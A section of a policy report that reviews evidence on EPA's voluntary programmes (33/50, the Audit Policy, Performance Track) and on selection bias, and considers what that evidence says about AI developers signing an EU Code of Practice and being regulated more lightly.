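Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that chemical firms had strong incentives to join the programme, including public recognition and the chance to avoid some of the costs of liability and mandatory regulation. Joining reduced firms' toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. It also lowered their current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability.

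Innes and Sam looked more directly at inspections, using data on 325 manufacturing firms to estimate what made a firm join in 1991. They also tracked 319 of those firms, with 1,257 facilities, from 1989 to 1995. A firm that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 was about 12 percentage points more likely to join than an otherwise similar firm. Firms with more past inspections were also more likely to join.

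This would be expected if firms joined to be inspected less, but the data can't show executives' motives. A firm that had just been in trouble might also have joined to repair its reputation.

Members did get some relief, whatever EPA had said. These are Innes and Sam's raw figures, before any adjustment for differences between the firms:

| Share of facilities in an average year | Members | Non-members |
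|---|---|---|
| At least one inspection, 1989–91 | 32.3% | 25.4% |
| At least one inspection, 1992–95 | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Enforcement action, 1989–91 | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Enforcement action, 1992–95 | 7.5% | 10.6% |

Innes and Sam estimated, after adjusting for size, past violations and other differences, that by 1995 membership had cut a facility's inspections by 37 percent and its chance of an enforcement action by 44 percent. A different statistical model put the fall in inspections at 26 percent. These estimates depend heavily on the adjustment, because the average number of inspections per facility rose by about the same amount for members and non-members. Innes and Sam attribute this to members being much larger, at a time when inspectors were turning their attention to large firms.

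The evidence on pollution is more mixed. Innes and Sam estimated that the programme cut members' releases by over 45 percent of their 1990 level, while Khanna and Damon estimated less than 19 percent. At least 70 percent of the effect came in 1992, before inspections had fallen noticeably. This speed might mean that some firms had already planned their cuts when they joined.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, found no effect. They studied 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 member firms, comparing those that had made their own commitments with those that hadn't. Releases fell, but not because of the commitments. This test is demanding and perhaps unfair, because it would miss the effect of a parent company cutting pollution at all its plants. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that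 participants did cut releases faster, though the effect was weaker when participation was measured by firm rather than by facility.

### How selection distorts the comparison

These studies disagree partly because firms chose whether to join. In an invented example, a programme has no effect and all firms are the same size. Some firms are already modernising their plants and will cut releases by 40 percent whether or not they join, while the rest will cut them by 10 percent. Modernisers like the publicity, so they make up 80 of the 100 firms that join and 20 of the 100 that stay out.

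| | Joined | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Modernising firms | 80, each cutting 40% | 20, each cutting 40% |
| Other firms | 20, each cutting 10% | 80, each cutting 10% |
| Average cut | 34% | 16% |

The members seem to have done more than twice as well as non-members, though joining changed nothing. Inspection rates can mislead in the same way. Inspectors tend to leave clean plants alone, so members may be inspected less because their plants are clean rather than because they joined.

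In 33/50, though, the members were not obviously the cleaner firms. Innes and Sam found that members cut their releases by 18.5 percent between 1988 and 1990, while non-members cut theirs by 35.5 percent. This weakens critics' suspicion that firms joined because they had already made most of the cuts, which was possible because the targets were measured from 1988. But it introduces another possible bias, since a firm that has put off cheap improvements has more of them left to make.

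Innes and Sam tried to correct for selection. They estimated how likely each firm was to join, then added a term to their pollution model for unmeasured traits that affect both joining and pollution. The term was statistically significant, so simply comparing firms that joined with firms that didn't would have misled them. This kind of correction still depends on assumptions about the unmeasured traits.

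A simple comparison of AI companies would have the same problem. OpenAI and Anthropic had safety policies long before they signed the Code, so if they now test their models more carefully than Meta does, that alone wouldn't show that signing caused it.

### The Audit Policy

EPA's Audit Policy is closer to the Code in one respect, because it concerns duties that companies already have. Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* explains that under the policy, issued in 1995, EPA reduces or drops civil penalties for violations that a company finds through its own audits, discloses and corrects within 60 days.

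A few thousand companies had reported their own violations to EPA by 2008, according to SEJ's *Is EPA's Get Out Jail Free Program Working?* The yearly number peaked in 2005 and then dropped, and EPA launched two initiatives in August 2008 to reverse the decline. Unlike the other two programmes, the self-disclosure policy survived. NMFRC's guide to self-audit rules, *Looking for Trouble?*, describes it as a formal EPA statement of the incentives and conditions for disclosing violations, not a law.

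In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) studied facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves. On average, these facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. But both results came from facilities with clean records, which got what Toffel and Short call an "inspection holiday". They found no good evidence of either better conduct or lighter scrutiny for facilities with worse records.

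In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that lighter inspection was warranted because companies that reported their own violations went on to comply better. Those companies may already have been improving, so self-reporting may not have caused the better compliance. That matters less to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, because self-reporting can still help it predict which companies will comply.

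A company's voluntary act tells a regulator something useful about the company only if it takes effort or carries risk. Toffel and Short argue that most voluntary programmes are so easy to join that careless companies can join too, whereas a company that admits a violation takes a real risk. By that standard, the small firms that emailed the Commission a form in 2025 told it almost nothing about themselves. A large developer that hands over its Safety and Security Framework and Model Reports gives the AI Office more information.

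*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. It compared 551 companies that disclosed violations under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that hadn't used it but had been caught breaking an environmental law. Large companies used the policy more, mostly to disclose violations of reporting requirements rather than more serious breaches of emission limits or permits.

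That result conflicts with Innes and Sam's, but the choice of control group may explain some of the difference. Every company in that group had already attracted a regulator's attention, and a comparison with companies that had never been caught might have produced a different result.

### Performance Track

Performance Track, which began in 2000, made the most explicit offer of the three. According to Coglianese and Nash's *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014), members had to stay in substantial compliance with the law and make progress towards their own environmental goals, which went beyond legal requirements. In return, EPA praised them publicly, relaxed some reporting and permit rules, and gave them low priority for routine inspections.

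EPA (2002) justified the lower inspection priority by pointing to members' own compliance audits and yearly certifications. The promise applied only when inspectors had no specific reason to suspect a violation. It is unclear how many inspections it spared members.

Over the programme's life, 783 facilities joined, and 547 were members when it ended. Five organisations, including 3M, Johnson & Johnson and the US Postal Service, accounted for 142 of its members.

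Coglianese and Nash surveyed members and non-members of the programme and studied five matched pairs of facilities. They found little evidence that members performed better than similar facilities in the same industries. Members, whom they call "extroverts", stood out mainly for valuing government recognition and seeking contact with officials and local communities. So the programme with the clearest offer of relief seems to have drawn facilities that liked being noticed, which counts against the view that relief was the main attraction.

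They also describe a "participation paradox", in which programmes with bigger rewards attract fewer participants. This is probably because an agency has to be more selective when the reward is more valuable. The Commission has largely avoided this problem by letting any current or future provider sign the Code without first passing a test, but it must then find out which signatories deserve the lighter treatment.

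Performance Track ended abruptly. *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2007) had found no clear plans connecting the programme's activities with its goals. Lisa Jackson, who took over EPA in January 2009, had already dismissed the programme as window dressing. She halted it on 16 March, and nine days later EPA (2009) told members that their low inspection priority was "no longer in effect". The Commission's promises to signatories are also mostly enforcement policy, and it could withdraw them about as easily.

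Reviews of voluntary programmes in general have been unenthusiastic. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) describes an analysis by Darnall and Sides that pooled nine studies from 1999 to 2007 and found that participants did no better than non-participants. Darnall said that some participants took the credit without keeping to the goals. Resources (2007), the magazine of a Washington research institute, also found no truly convincing evidence of dramatic improvements.

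### How far the results carry over to the Code

The American evidence makes the Commission's theory plausible. Firms under more scrutiny were more likely to join 33/50, and members received less scrutiny after joining, even though EPA had officially said they would not. The Commission openly announced that it would regulate signatories more lightly, which should have made its offer more attractive. EPA also asked 33/50 members to do more than the law required, whereas the Commission says the Code does not go beyond the law.

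Performance Track members lost their low priority for inspection when inspectors suspected a problem, and under the Audit Policy only facilities with clean records got a break from inspections. The AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, after their testing incidents, fit that pattern.

Nobody could repeat Innes and Sam's study on the Code, because too few companies are involved. Their result about enforcement actions was a difference of 12 percentage points across 325 firms. This report compares only eight leading Western developers: the six that signed in full, plus Meta and xAI. One different decision among the eight would have moved the sign-up rate by 12.5 points, so a single executive's opinion could hide or imitate an effect of the size Innes and Sam found. Meta's refusal therefore doesn't refute the American finding any more than the six full signatures confirm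 it.

The companies invited to join 33/50 also had experience of inspections. In the three years around its launch, roughly three in ten of the facilities in the sample had at least one inspection a year, so a manager could judge what fewer visits would be worth. The companies that signed the Code in 2025 had no such experience with the AI Office, which was new, could not yet fine them, and still has few staff for enforcement. The signatories' expected saving, F in the participation condition, was largely a guess about how a future regulator would behave.

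Pollution is also easier to measure than systemic risk. Factories had to report their releases of each 33/50 chemical every year, whether or not they joined the programme, which gave researchers a baseline and a comparison group. Even with these figures, researchers disagree about whether the programme reduced pollution. There is no yearly count of systemic risk, and outsiders can't tell how much less likely a company's model has become to help with a cyberattack, or whether signing the Code contributed.
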